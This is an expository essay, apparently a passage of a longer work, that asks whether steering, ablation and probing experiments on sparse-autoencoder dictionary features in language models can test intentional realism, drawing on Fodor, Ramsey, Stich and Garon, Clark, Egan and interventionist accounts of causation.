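# The causal efficacy of dictionary features as a test of intentional realism

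## Intentional realism, dictionary features and the experiments that connect them

Intentional realism is the view that propositional attitudes such as beliefs and desires exist, have content and cause behavior, much as everyday psychology says. A propositional attitude pairs an attitude (believing, wanting, fearing) with a content that can be true or false, fulfilled or unfulfilled. For example, John goes to the store because he wants milk and believes the store sells it. Realists take this explanation to be causal in the ordinary sense, meaning that the desire and the belief are states inside John that together cause him to go.

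Philosophers have mostly debated this view in relation to human minds, where no experimenter can directly strengthen or weaken a single belief. Language models allow something closer to that, because their internal states are lists of numbers that an experimenter can read and overwrite. Since 2023, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to split those lists into thousands or millions of pieces called dictionary features, many of which have labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". If strengthening a feature changes the model's text in a way that fits the label, the feature looks like a discrete, meaningful cause of behavior, which is roughly what realists take a belief to be. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe how some researchers already map feature directions and circuits onto beliefs, desires and intentions,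 and object that the methods are too fragile to support the mapping.

### What the realist is committed to

The best-known defense of intentional realism is *Psychosemantics* (1987), by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a critical notice of the book, set out the test that Fodor proposed. A psychology endorses the attitudes just in case it postulates states that meet three conditions:

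1. They are semantically evaluable. A belief is true or false; a desire is fulfilled or not.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalizations of everyday belief-desire psychology are largely true of them. One such generalization is that people who want something, and think a certain action will get it, tend to do it if nothing stands in the way.

Fodor stipulated these and declined to argue with anyone whose intuitions differed. On this account, vindicating the attitudes means showing that a respectable science could include states of this kind. Jones and colleagues ask why science should matter here, since no science recognizes comfortable chairs or Picasso prints and nobody doubts that those exist. They answer on Fodor's behalf that we accept the attitudes because they explain behavior. People still call each other phlegmatic, but they no longer explain the temperament by an excess of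 phlegm. If beliefs caused nothing, we could likewise keep the word "belief", but beliefs would not explain what people do. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, quote the philosopher Fred Dretske, who similarly could not see why beliefs and desires would be worth having if they made no causal difference to behavior.

Experiments on dictionary features bear mainly on the second condition, causal powers. They bear on the first only to the extent that a feature's label correctly describes its content, and they hardly bear on the third unless several features interact as a belief and a desire would.

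According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor held that a mature psychology must posit states that are about things and that figure in causal explanations and laws. He left it to research to determine which states those are, and did not insist that psychology keep the categories "belief" and "desire". A feature would therefore not have to match an everyday belief exactly to count in the realist's favor. Opponents of realism include instrumentalists, who treat talk of beliefs as a useful device for prediction, and eliminativists, who deny that beliefs and desires exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that eliminativism is correct if the mind works like a network that stores all its information across the same connections.

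### Activations and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The network first maps each token to a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list, and each layer mixes in information from the other tokens in the text (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The list that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it.

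Most neurons in neural networks respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image-recognition network responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who looked for beliefs in neurons like these would conclude, as eliminativists do, that there are no beliefs.

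The superposition hypothesis is one explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents each meaningful property of its input as a direction in the space of activations, usually not the direction of any single neuron. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can represent more properties than it has neurons. This causes interference, meaning that when one property is present, others appear slightly present too. If each property is rare, two are seldom present at once, and the network can filter out the small amount of interference that remains.

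Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They gave one network five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. The result proves that superposition can happen, but the researchers thought it very unclear how much carries over to full-sized networks.

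Training to predict text can also produce mixed neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron.

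### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, researchers can try to recover that stock. To do this, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network with two parts, on a large sample of the language model's activations.

The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

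Here **w***ᵢ* is a list of learned weights and *bᵢ* is a learned offset. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a feature is off when its sum is negative.

The decoder rebuilds the activation. Each feature has a fixed direction **d***ᵢ*, and the decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

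Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make a loss small. With directions of length one, the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty pushes training toward descriptions that use few features, when the SAE could otherwise use hundreds for every input.

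Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their three dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

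An SAE learns to describe a language model's activations, and a good description may or may not match how the model computes. The SAE's loss has no term for what the model does next. Bricken and colleagues saw this omission as an advantage, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. They were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact, though features that recurred across different models inclined them toward the first view.

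### A small example

This example uses an activation of only three numbers, **x** = (3.2, 0.3, 1.6), and a dictionary of four features with invented labels. The decoder's constant is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridges | (1, 0, 0) | 3.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| fog | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| the sea | (0, 0, 1) | 1.6 − 3.2 = −1.6 | 0 |
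| San Francisco | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.4 = 2.0 | 2.0 |

Two features are active. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3.2, 0, 1.6), and the error, the original minus the reconstruction, is (0, 0.3, 0).

With λ = 1, the loss is 0.09 for the error plus 4 for the strengths, or 4.09. Keeping "bridges" and "San Francisco" as they are and setting "fog" to 0.3 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss would be 4.3. Using "bridges", "fog" and "the sea" at strengths of 3.2, 0.3 and 1.6 would also be perfect, with a loss of 5.1. Because of the penalty, then, the loss is lower when the description omits the faint trace of fog. The trace remains in the activation, where later layers of the language model can still use it. The penalty also means that setting the two active strengths a little below 2 lowers the loss, a distortion that Templeton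 and colleagues call shrinkage and count among the method's known faults.

### Changing a feature and reading it

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs so as to change its output. The usual way of steering with an SAE is clamping, which fixes one feature's strength at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, change the one strength in the reconstruction, and add the error back untouched. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the same procedure in equations, which reduce to a single line. If α is the chosen value, the new activation is

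$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the example, clamping "bridges" to 10 gives (11.2, 0.3, 1.6). The trace of fog remains because the SAE's error was added back. Without that step, the experiment would have changed "bridges" and also removed everything the SAE failed to capture. Anthropic clamped one feature high in this way in its demonstration model, Golden Gate Claude.

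Ablation removes a feature's contribution, usually by setting its strength to zero. Removing "San Francisco" subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the activation. To measure a feature's effect, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, run the model once on the full reconstruction, here (3.2, 0, 1.6), and once on the reconstruction without the feature, here (2, 0, 0). The effect is the difference between the two sets of scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If they had compared the ablated reconstruction with the original activation, the loss of the fog, which the reconstruction leaves out, would have counted as an effect of removing "San Francisco".

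Ablation tests what a feature contributed to a particular activation, whereas clamping tests what the feature can do. In the example, "the sea" has a strength of zero, so it contributed nothing, and ablating it correctly changes nothing. Clamping it to 5 would add (0, 0, 5) to the activation and might make the model write about waves, but that wouldn't show whether the feature ever has this effect without intervention.

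An experimenter can also add a direction to the activation without any SAE. Adding 5 × (1, 0, 0) gives (8.2, 0.3, 1.6). This shifts the activation by the same amount whatever its starting value, whereas clamping sets the feature to a fixed value. A common alternative to a dictionary direction is the difference-in-means, which is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that lack it. If the averages were (3, 0.2, 1) and (1, 0.2, 0), the direction would be (2, 0, 1).

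A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations without changing them, using texts already sorted by whether they contain the concept. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the total passes a threshold, which is also how an SAE's encoder switches a feature on. Jørgensen and Hansen accordingly treat an SAE as a large set of probes whose labels nobody knows in advance. A successful probe is weak evidence of causation because, as Millière and Buckner point out, it shows that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. They contrast probing with an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

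### Where the labels come from

Dictionary features come without labels, and with millions of them to describe, the work usually falls to another language model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline for this. The pipeline runs a sample of 10 million tokens through the model being studied and records where each feature activates. For each feature, an explainer model is given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description. A scoring model is then given the description and has to distinguish excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that do not. Using only the strongest excerpts yields crisp labels that miss the feature's weaker uses, while using a wide spread can yield labels too vague to be informative.

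A label made in this way summarizes when a feature is active, but it may not describe what the feature does. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could in principle respond reliably to something and have no function. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes a similar point with toy networks whose true features are known. Even a perfect match between a dictionary direction and a true feature is only a correlation, since the encoder may fail to activate the dictionary feature when the true feature is present.

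A feature's label sometimes fails to describe its effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war in the model's output. The two concepts are related, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based on the inputs alone would have missed the connection to war. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation and has no simple description in terms of input.

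To see how common the problem is, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified features one at a time and collected the resulting text. A judge model then tried to pick that text out of three sets, using only the feature's label. For one group of features in Google's Gemma 2 model, the judge chose correctly about 49 percent of the time with labels based on activating excerpts, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With labels based on the features' effects on output, it chose correctly 55 to 57 percent of the time. The usual labels therefore carry some information about effects, but not much.

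Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest that this is because many features specialize in either detecting a word or producing it. One feature from an early layer of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". Moderate amplification had no effect related to that word, and strong amplification made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature from a later layer, whose direction favors words for hair, scored zero on their measure of tracking such words in the input, yet at the right strength it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both detecting a word and producing it. This is awkward for a realist, because a belief is supposed to both respond to how things are and guide what the believer does.

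A feature also often represents only a concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", which is neither true nor false, whereas the content of a belief is a proposition, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is red". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) allows that some features may correspond to propositions, and some even to attitudes, such as goals or degrees of uncertainty, but he sees a list of active features as at most a step toward a record of what a system believes and wants.

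A feature's label is best treated as a hypothesis that intervention can confirm or refute. Confirmation is informative because neither the training of the dictionary nor the usual labeling uses the feature's effects. The experiments have to establish whether changing a feature changes the model's behavior as its label predicts, and whether the feature has the same role when the model processes ordinary text without intervention.

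## The requirement that a single belief can cause an action

How much a successful experiment on a feature would support intentional realism depends on what a belief has to be. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs and other attitudes are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help cause other attitudes and behavior. They trained a small neural network that seemed to contain no such states, and concluded that if human memory works like that network, there are no beliefs.

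In 1990 they thought it was too early to tell whether human memory works like that. They noted that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could instead reject the networks as models of human memory.

### Propositional modularity

"Functionally discrete" means, roughly, that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay the same. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues allow for some dependence between beliefs. Nobody could have this belief without knowing something about cars and keys, and someone who learns where the keys are may also conclude that they are not in the ignition. Egan (1995) adds in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can phone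 him. Beliefs therefore seldom change one at a time, and it is more realistic to require only that a small cluster of them can change while the rest stay the same.

Attitudes are semantically interpretable in that everyday generalizations about them refer to their contents. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe there is a dog nearby. People who believe the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learn that there is snow, typically conclude that it will be late.

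Two examples illustrate the causal part of the claim. In one, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either pair of attitudes would be enough to cause her to go. We ordinarily suppose there is a fact about which pair caused her to go, or whether both did. Perhaps she went only to see the assistant, and the desire to send e-mail played no part, though it might have caused her to go if she had not wanted to see him.

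The other example concerns inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that fact here.

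Both examples assume what Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, calls individual efficacy, the principle that there is usually a fact about whether a particular belief played a causal role on a particular occasion. Many older psychological models of memory satisfy this principle. In the semantic networks of the 1970s, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeler can delete one proposition without changing the others, and can check which propositions a given search activated. For example, a search might end without reaching the proposition that cats have paws.

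### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network of a different kind, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encode the subject of the proposition and eight encode the predicate, as in these four cases:

| Proposition | Subject | Predicate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
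| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |

The four hidden units are neurons that each receive all the inputs, and the output unit is a neuron that receives their results. Each neuron also has an offset, called its bias. Training by backpropagation adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified some propositions outside the training set, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

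A network of this shape has 68 weights and 5 biases. For "Dogs have fur", half of the inputs are zero, so their weights contribute nothing, and the answer depends on 41 of the 73 parameters. The answer for "Cats have fur" also depends on 41 parameters, 33 of which are the same.

Each weight in the network helps to store many propositions, and no separate part of the network represents "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues therefore say it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition helped cause an answer. If our own memories are like this, there is no fact about whether Clouseau used his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel.

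They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights and biases differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable group of these differences corresponded to the added proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues also use the two networks to make an argument that Fodor suggested to them. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, a group with something in common that can figure in general laws. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless other networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing that all these networks share at the level of units and weights.

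Concluding that there are no beliefs takes a further step. A badly mistaken theory can be about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets, or it can posit something that doesn't, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Ramsey and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether the better theory contains anything similar enough to the old posit to count as the same thing, which they admit is a judgment call. Stich later came to doubt that such cases have a right answer. He argues that no correct theory determines what a word like "belief" refers to when the theory behind it is seriously mistaken, so eliminativism may be neither true nor false. So even if experiments showed that a language model has no discrete states of the required kind, concluding that it has no beliefs would require this contested step.

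### The 1990 replies and what they mean for features

The argument applies to networks with three properties. They store information in a distributed way, their individual hidden units have no natural interpretation, and their designers offer them as accounts of psychology rather than of the hardware that implements it. Language models have the first two properties if we look only at weights and neurons. The third matters less when the question is whether a language model itself has beliefs, rather than whether it is a good model of a human mind.

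Some critics objected that Network A was a toy. They doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of propositions, and they pointed out that we can tell Henry where the keys are without retraining his whole memory. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their thesis was only a conditional, so it would survive even if networks like theirs were bad models of memory. Language models have since removed much of the worry about scale. These models are also trained by backpropagation, store far more than a few thousand propositions, and can use a single new fact from a prompt without retraining.

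Another objection was that networks like A might store propositions separately in a code that nobody had noticed. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Someone looking at the addresses would not see where the sentence was, but someone who understood the system could erase it and leave the other sentences intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such a code and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. But they put the burden of proof on the critic because they did not consider the mere possibility a serious threat.

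Dictionary features matter to the debate because of this concession. A feature's direction usually spans many neurons, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would miss it, much as someone inspecting single addresses would miss the sentence. If features are the parts a model computes with, the model can have discrete, interpretable states even if its neurons are uninterpretable.

Finding features does not yet meet the burden of proof, though. An SAE would list separate parts for any network, and to support the comparison with the word processor, an experimenter would also have to erase one item and leave the others intact. In addition, many features stand for single concepts, whereas the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind was a code for propositions.

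Some critics proposed that a belief might be a pattern of activation across the network's hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own set of four values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, while a pattern of activation exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you may not have thought about it until now. A network also has only one such pattern at a time, but a person has a great many beliefs at once.

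Many features can be active on the same token, which partly solves the problem of number. The problem of duration remains, because a feature's strength changes from token to token and is usually zero. At most, then, an active feature could be like an occurrent belief (one in current use), not the standing belief about kangaroos.

How serious this problem is depends on whether standing and occurrent beliefs need the same explanation, and Egan thinks they do not. She points out that theories in which the mind manipulates sentence-like symbols face the same problem, since no mind has room for a separate symbol for each of a person's beliefs. Their defenders say the mind stores some beliefs explicitly and is merely disposed to form the others. Egan suggests that a network's learned connections could similarly explain standing beliefs, and its current activation could explain occurrent ones.

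That suggestion resembles the last proposal that Ramsey and colleagues considered. Sugar is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water nearby. Network A likewise has a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur", and perhaps that disposition is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last but denied that these are separate, because the same weights underlie the network's response to every proposition. It is hard to say what it would mean for the disposition concerning the hotel to play a role in Clouseau's inference while the one concerning the train did not.

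Features suggest what it could mean for a single belief to cause an action. Suppose a model has one feature for the hotel's being closed and another for the train's being out of service. On a given occasion, the train feature might be active, and removing it might change the model's conclusion, while the hotel feature is at zero and so contributes nothing. An experimenter could then say that one disposition contributed to the conclusion and the other did not, which is the distinction Ramsey and colleagues thought nobody could draw. Although the features would be discrete when active, they might not be discrete in storage, because the weights behind them may overlap so heavily that nobody could retrain the model to lose one without damaging the other.

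A small network may already show that representations stored together can act separately. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel present what they consider a counterexample to the 1990 argument. In their network, the nodes and connections that encode one representation can be causally active while some of the other representations they encode are not. The example works only if the parts that act separately are distributed. If each sits in its own small part of the network, Ramsey and colleagues could accept the example, because they never denied that such localized networks fit everyday psychology.

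### Clark's counterfactual test

The British philosopher Andy Clark tried to preserve the idea that a single belief can cause an action, without looking for a discrete state. As Stich reports the proposal, Clark first asks whether someone is the kind of being that can have beliefs, which he thinks requires a grasp of the relevant concepts and a conscious mental life. If so, a particular belief caused an action if the person would not have performed the action without it. Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999, the British emergency number. You wouldn't have dialed if you hadn't believed there was a crash, but you would have dialed even if you hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats didn't, even if the brain stores the two thoroughly mixed together.

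Stich objects that the test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, but if he had lacked it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Then the claim that he would not have drawn the inference without the belief about the train is false, even though that belief caused it. Stich adds that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion or several reasons for the same act.

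Clark's test is close to ablation, because setting a feature to zero shows what the model would have done without it. Stich's objection therefore applies to ablation too. If the output stays the same, the feature may have done nothing, or something else may have produced its effect once it was removed.

### Interventions and the weakness of the minimal standard

Experimenters who steer models rely on the idea that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way is a means of changing the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces how philosophers have refined this idea. Early versions appealed to the free acts of human agents. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the modern version, interventionism, which appeals to interventions instead. Woodward defines an intervention as an idealized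 experimental manipulation, in which a process from outside the system, not necessarily involving a human, changes one variable.

An intervention has to be surgical, meaning that it can change the effect only through the supposed cause. The encyclopedia uses two examples to explain why. A barometer's reading falls before storms because low air pressure causes both. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the needle by hand to match, low readings will still precede storms, even though they don't cause them. In the other example, an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because they expect it to work.

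On the minimal interventionist standard, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability, in at least some circumstances. For a feature whose strength would ordinarily be 2, and for a next token *y*, the condition could be

$$P(y \mid \text{text},\, do(f_i = 10)) \neq P(y \mid \text{text},\, do(f_i = 2))$$

where *do* is Pearl's notation for setting a value from outside, as opposed to observing it.

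Clamping a feature may not change that feature alone. In the earlier three-number example, clamping "bridges" from 2 to 10 changed the activation from (3.2, 0.3, 1.6) to (11.2, 0.3, 1.6). If we put the new activation through the SAE's encoder, "bridges" has a strength of 10, as intended, but "San Francisco" has also risen, from 2 to 0.5 × 11.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.4 = 6. If the model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge, the experimenter could not be sure which feature was responsible.

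Even a perfectly precise change would establish little by itself, because the minimal standard is so easy to meet. A large enough change to almost any weight in Network A will alter some of its answers, so its weights are causes of its answers. Yet Ramsey and colleagues offered this network as an example of a system without beliefs. Adding a large random list of numbers to an activation in a language model is also likely to change the text, but that would only show that activations affect the output, which nobody doubts.

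*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* discusses a case in which the minimal standard gives a misleading result. Samantha cannot read because her society's prejudice against people with dark skin kept her out of school. With different genes for skin color, she would have gone to school, so her genes meet the minimal standard for causing her illiteracy. Yet most people would be reluctant to say that her genes caused it. One explanation is that the relation depends heavily on background conditions, since the same genes would have no such effect without the prejudice.

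Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold as conditions change, and he allows that invariance comes in degrees. A feature that produced talk of war in one prompt and nothing relevant in a thousand others would be a poor candidate for a belief or a desire. But a belief need not have the same effect everywhere. The belief that it is raining makes people take umbrellas if they want to stay dry, and it may make a farmer with dry crops put away the hose. The way a belief combines with desires and other beliefs should remain stable, but experiments that change one feature and count related words do not test this.

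Causes also differ in how finely they control their effects. Cutting a piano's strings and pressing a different key both change the music, but only the keys let a player choose the tune. An intervention that makes a model write gibberish is like cutting the strings. A realist needs a cause more like the keys, where a change in content leads to a corresponding change in behavior and leaves most other things alone. The feature's label should also be neither too broad nor too narrow. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" affected the text in the same way whenever any landmark came up, "landmarks" would describe the cause better.

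Interventions do offer a way around Stich's objection to Clark. The experimenter can remove one possible cause while keeping the backup as it actually was. Suppose again that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train:

| Change | Belief about the train | Belief about the hotel | Does he infer that the butler is lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | in use | dormant | yes |
| Remove the belief about the hotel | in use | absent | yes |
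| Remove the belief about the train | absent | in use | yes |
| Remove the belief about the train and keep the other dormant | absent | dormant | no |

Removing either belief alone makes no difference, so Clark's test would count neither as a cause. Keeping the belief about the hotel dormant shows that the belief about the train caused the action. An experimenter can do something similar with features by removing one while holding the others at their ordinary strengths. But the method requires two states that the experimenter can control separately, which Ramsey and colleagues said Network A lacks. It can show which of several discrete states was the cause, but Clark wanted a test that would work even without discrete states.

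### Views on which beliefs need no discrete inner cause

The argument so far assumes that everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity. Several philosophers deny this, and if they are right, experiments on features provide much weaker evidence for or against the existence of beliefs.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is a believer, "whatever its innards", if we can reliably and extensively predict its behavior by attributing rational beliefs and desires to it. Dispositionalists hold a related view, that believing the train is out of service consists in being disposed to act, speak and reason accordingly. On both views, an experiment on features can show how a model produces its behavior, but it cannot refute the claim that the model has beliefs, as long as the model behaves in the right way.

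Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes two difficulties for Dennett. His view leaves it unclear how beliefs could cause anything, and it seems to count some systems as believers when it should not, such as a robot that looks up each response in an enormous table or a humanlike body that Martians control from a distance. Clark, who by then had moved closer to Dennett, accepted the first as a consequence of the view and denied that everyday psychology treats beliefs as straightforward causes. To exclude the robot and the Martian-controlled body, Clark required that a believer be able to recognize past mistakes in applying a concept and sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich replied that his cat probably cannot judge that it has misapplied a concept, and that his family would still insist that the cat has beliefs.

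Egan takes a position between Dennett and the 1990 argument. She accepts that beliefs and desires are inner causes. When we say that someone quit smoking because she believed it was harming her, we use "because" in the same sense as when we say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. But she denies that each belief must correspond to a discrete part of the network. A theory at one level can pick out distinct causes that look like arbitrary collections at a lower level. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anemia, which causes the disease whether or not biochemistry has any use for the structure that makes up the gene. The example is not ideal, because the disease comes from a single-letter change in one gene, which biochemists can describe exactly. A rise in interest rates would be a better example, because it can cause a family to put off buying a house but corresponds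 to no separate physical object.

Her evidence about everyday psychology comes partly from children. By about the age of six, they are skilled at explaining what people do by what they believe and want, but they show no sign of having views about how brains store beliefs. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary people are committed to any particular architecture. It is weaker evidence about what must be true for their explanations to be correct, since a child can also use the word "water" without any view about the chemistry of water. Stich came to a similar view of the whole debate in 1994, writing that what ordinary people think about beliefs is an empirical question that philosophers, himself included, had been trying to settle from the armchair.

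In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues against both realists and their opponents. If everyday psychology requires only that something in the head realizes beliefs, no discovery about networks is likely to refute it. If it requires a specific inner structure, a discovery could refute it, but Bogdan thinks everyday psychology has no such requirement. Realists face the same problem, because finding discrete states in a network cannot vindicate a commitment that isn't part of everyday psychology.

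On Egan's view, some discoveries about what causes behavior could still show that something is not a believer. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control its limbs and speech remotely. However well we can predict the robot's behavior, it is not a believer, because the behavior does not come from beliefs of its own. Similarly, a court would not treat a killing as a person's intentional act if it learned that a hypnotist had made them kill. A steered language model is in a somewhat similar position. The experimenter changes its inner states rather than directly controlling its output, but the cause of the unusual text still lies partly outside the model. The text is therefore weak evidence of what the model itself believes.

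A practical argument also supports the behavior-first approach. Friedman and Duede point out that a person can accept a claim for some practical purpose without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Like belief, acceptance guides action and shows some consistency. Telling them apart requires observing behavior in many settings to see whether the state changes with the evidence or with the practical stakes. A feature that steers a model's answers might correspond to either belief or acceptance.

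Even if a belief can exist without a discrete cause, finding such a cause would show that a model has inner states of the sort that Fodor's realism describes. Failing to find one would leave open whether the model has beliefs, so the experiments are a stronger test of Fodor's realism than of belief in general.

### Five questions for the experiments

The debate yields five tests for any feature proposed as a belief, a desire or a part of one. A single weight in Network A could pass the first two, so a feature must pass more than those.

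1. **Does changing the state change behavior?** This is the minimal interventionist standard. A feature that fails it under every intervention has no causal powers of the relevant kind.
2. **Did the state contribute on an ordinary occasion?** Individual efficacy concerns what Alice's desire actually did, and not only what it could have done. The experimenter has to allow for backup causes.
3. **Can the state be changed alone?** Henry can forget where the keys are and remember the rest. If changing one feature also changes many unrelated ones, the feature is not functionally discrete.
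4. **Does the effect fit the content?** The change in behavior should be one that the content would explain. The attitude matters as well, because, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes, believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside explain very different actions.
5. **Does the same kind of state recur across systems?** Ramsey and colleagues found nothing that all the networks storing "Dogs have fur" had in common. If separately trained models, or separately trained dictionaries, contain matching features with matching effects, that part of their argument is weaker.

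## Amplifying a feature: Golden Gate Claude and later steering studies

The best-known experiments on dictionary features amplify one feature and check whether the model's text changes as the label predicts. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues did this with features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Later researchers tested how far they could amplify a feature before the model broke down, how often the effect matched the label, and whether a random change of the same size worked as well.

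### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

To find features worth studying, Templeton and colleagues mostly gave the model a short prompt and listed the features that were most active on a particular word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature came from the largest dictionary, and its strongest activations were almost all on references to that bridge. Other features on the list responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The researchers studied the bridge feature and three others closely because these were easy to interpret, and cautioned that the four were not a representative sample.

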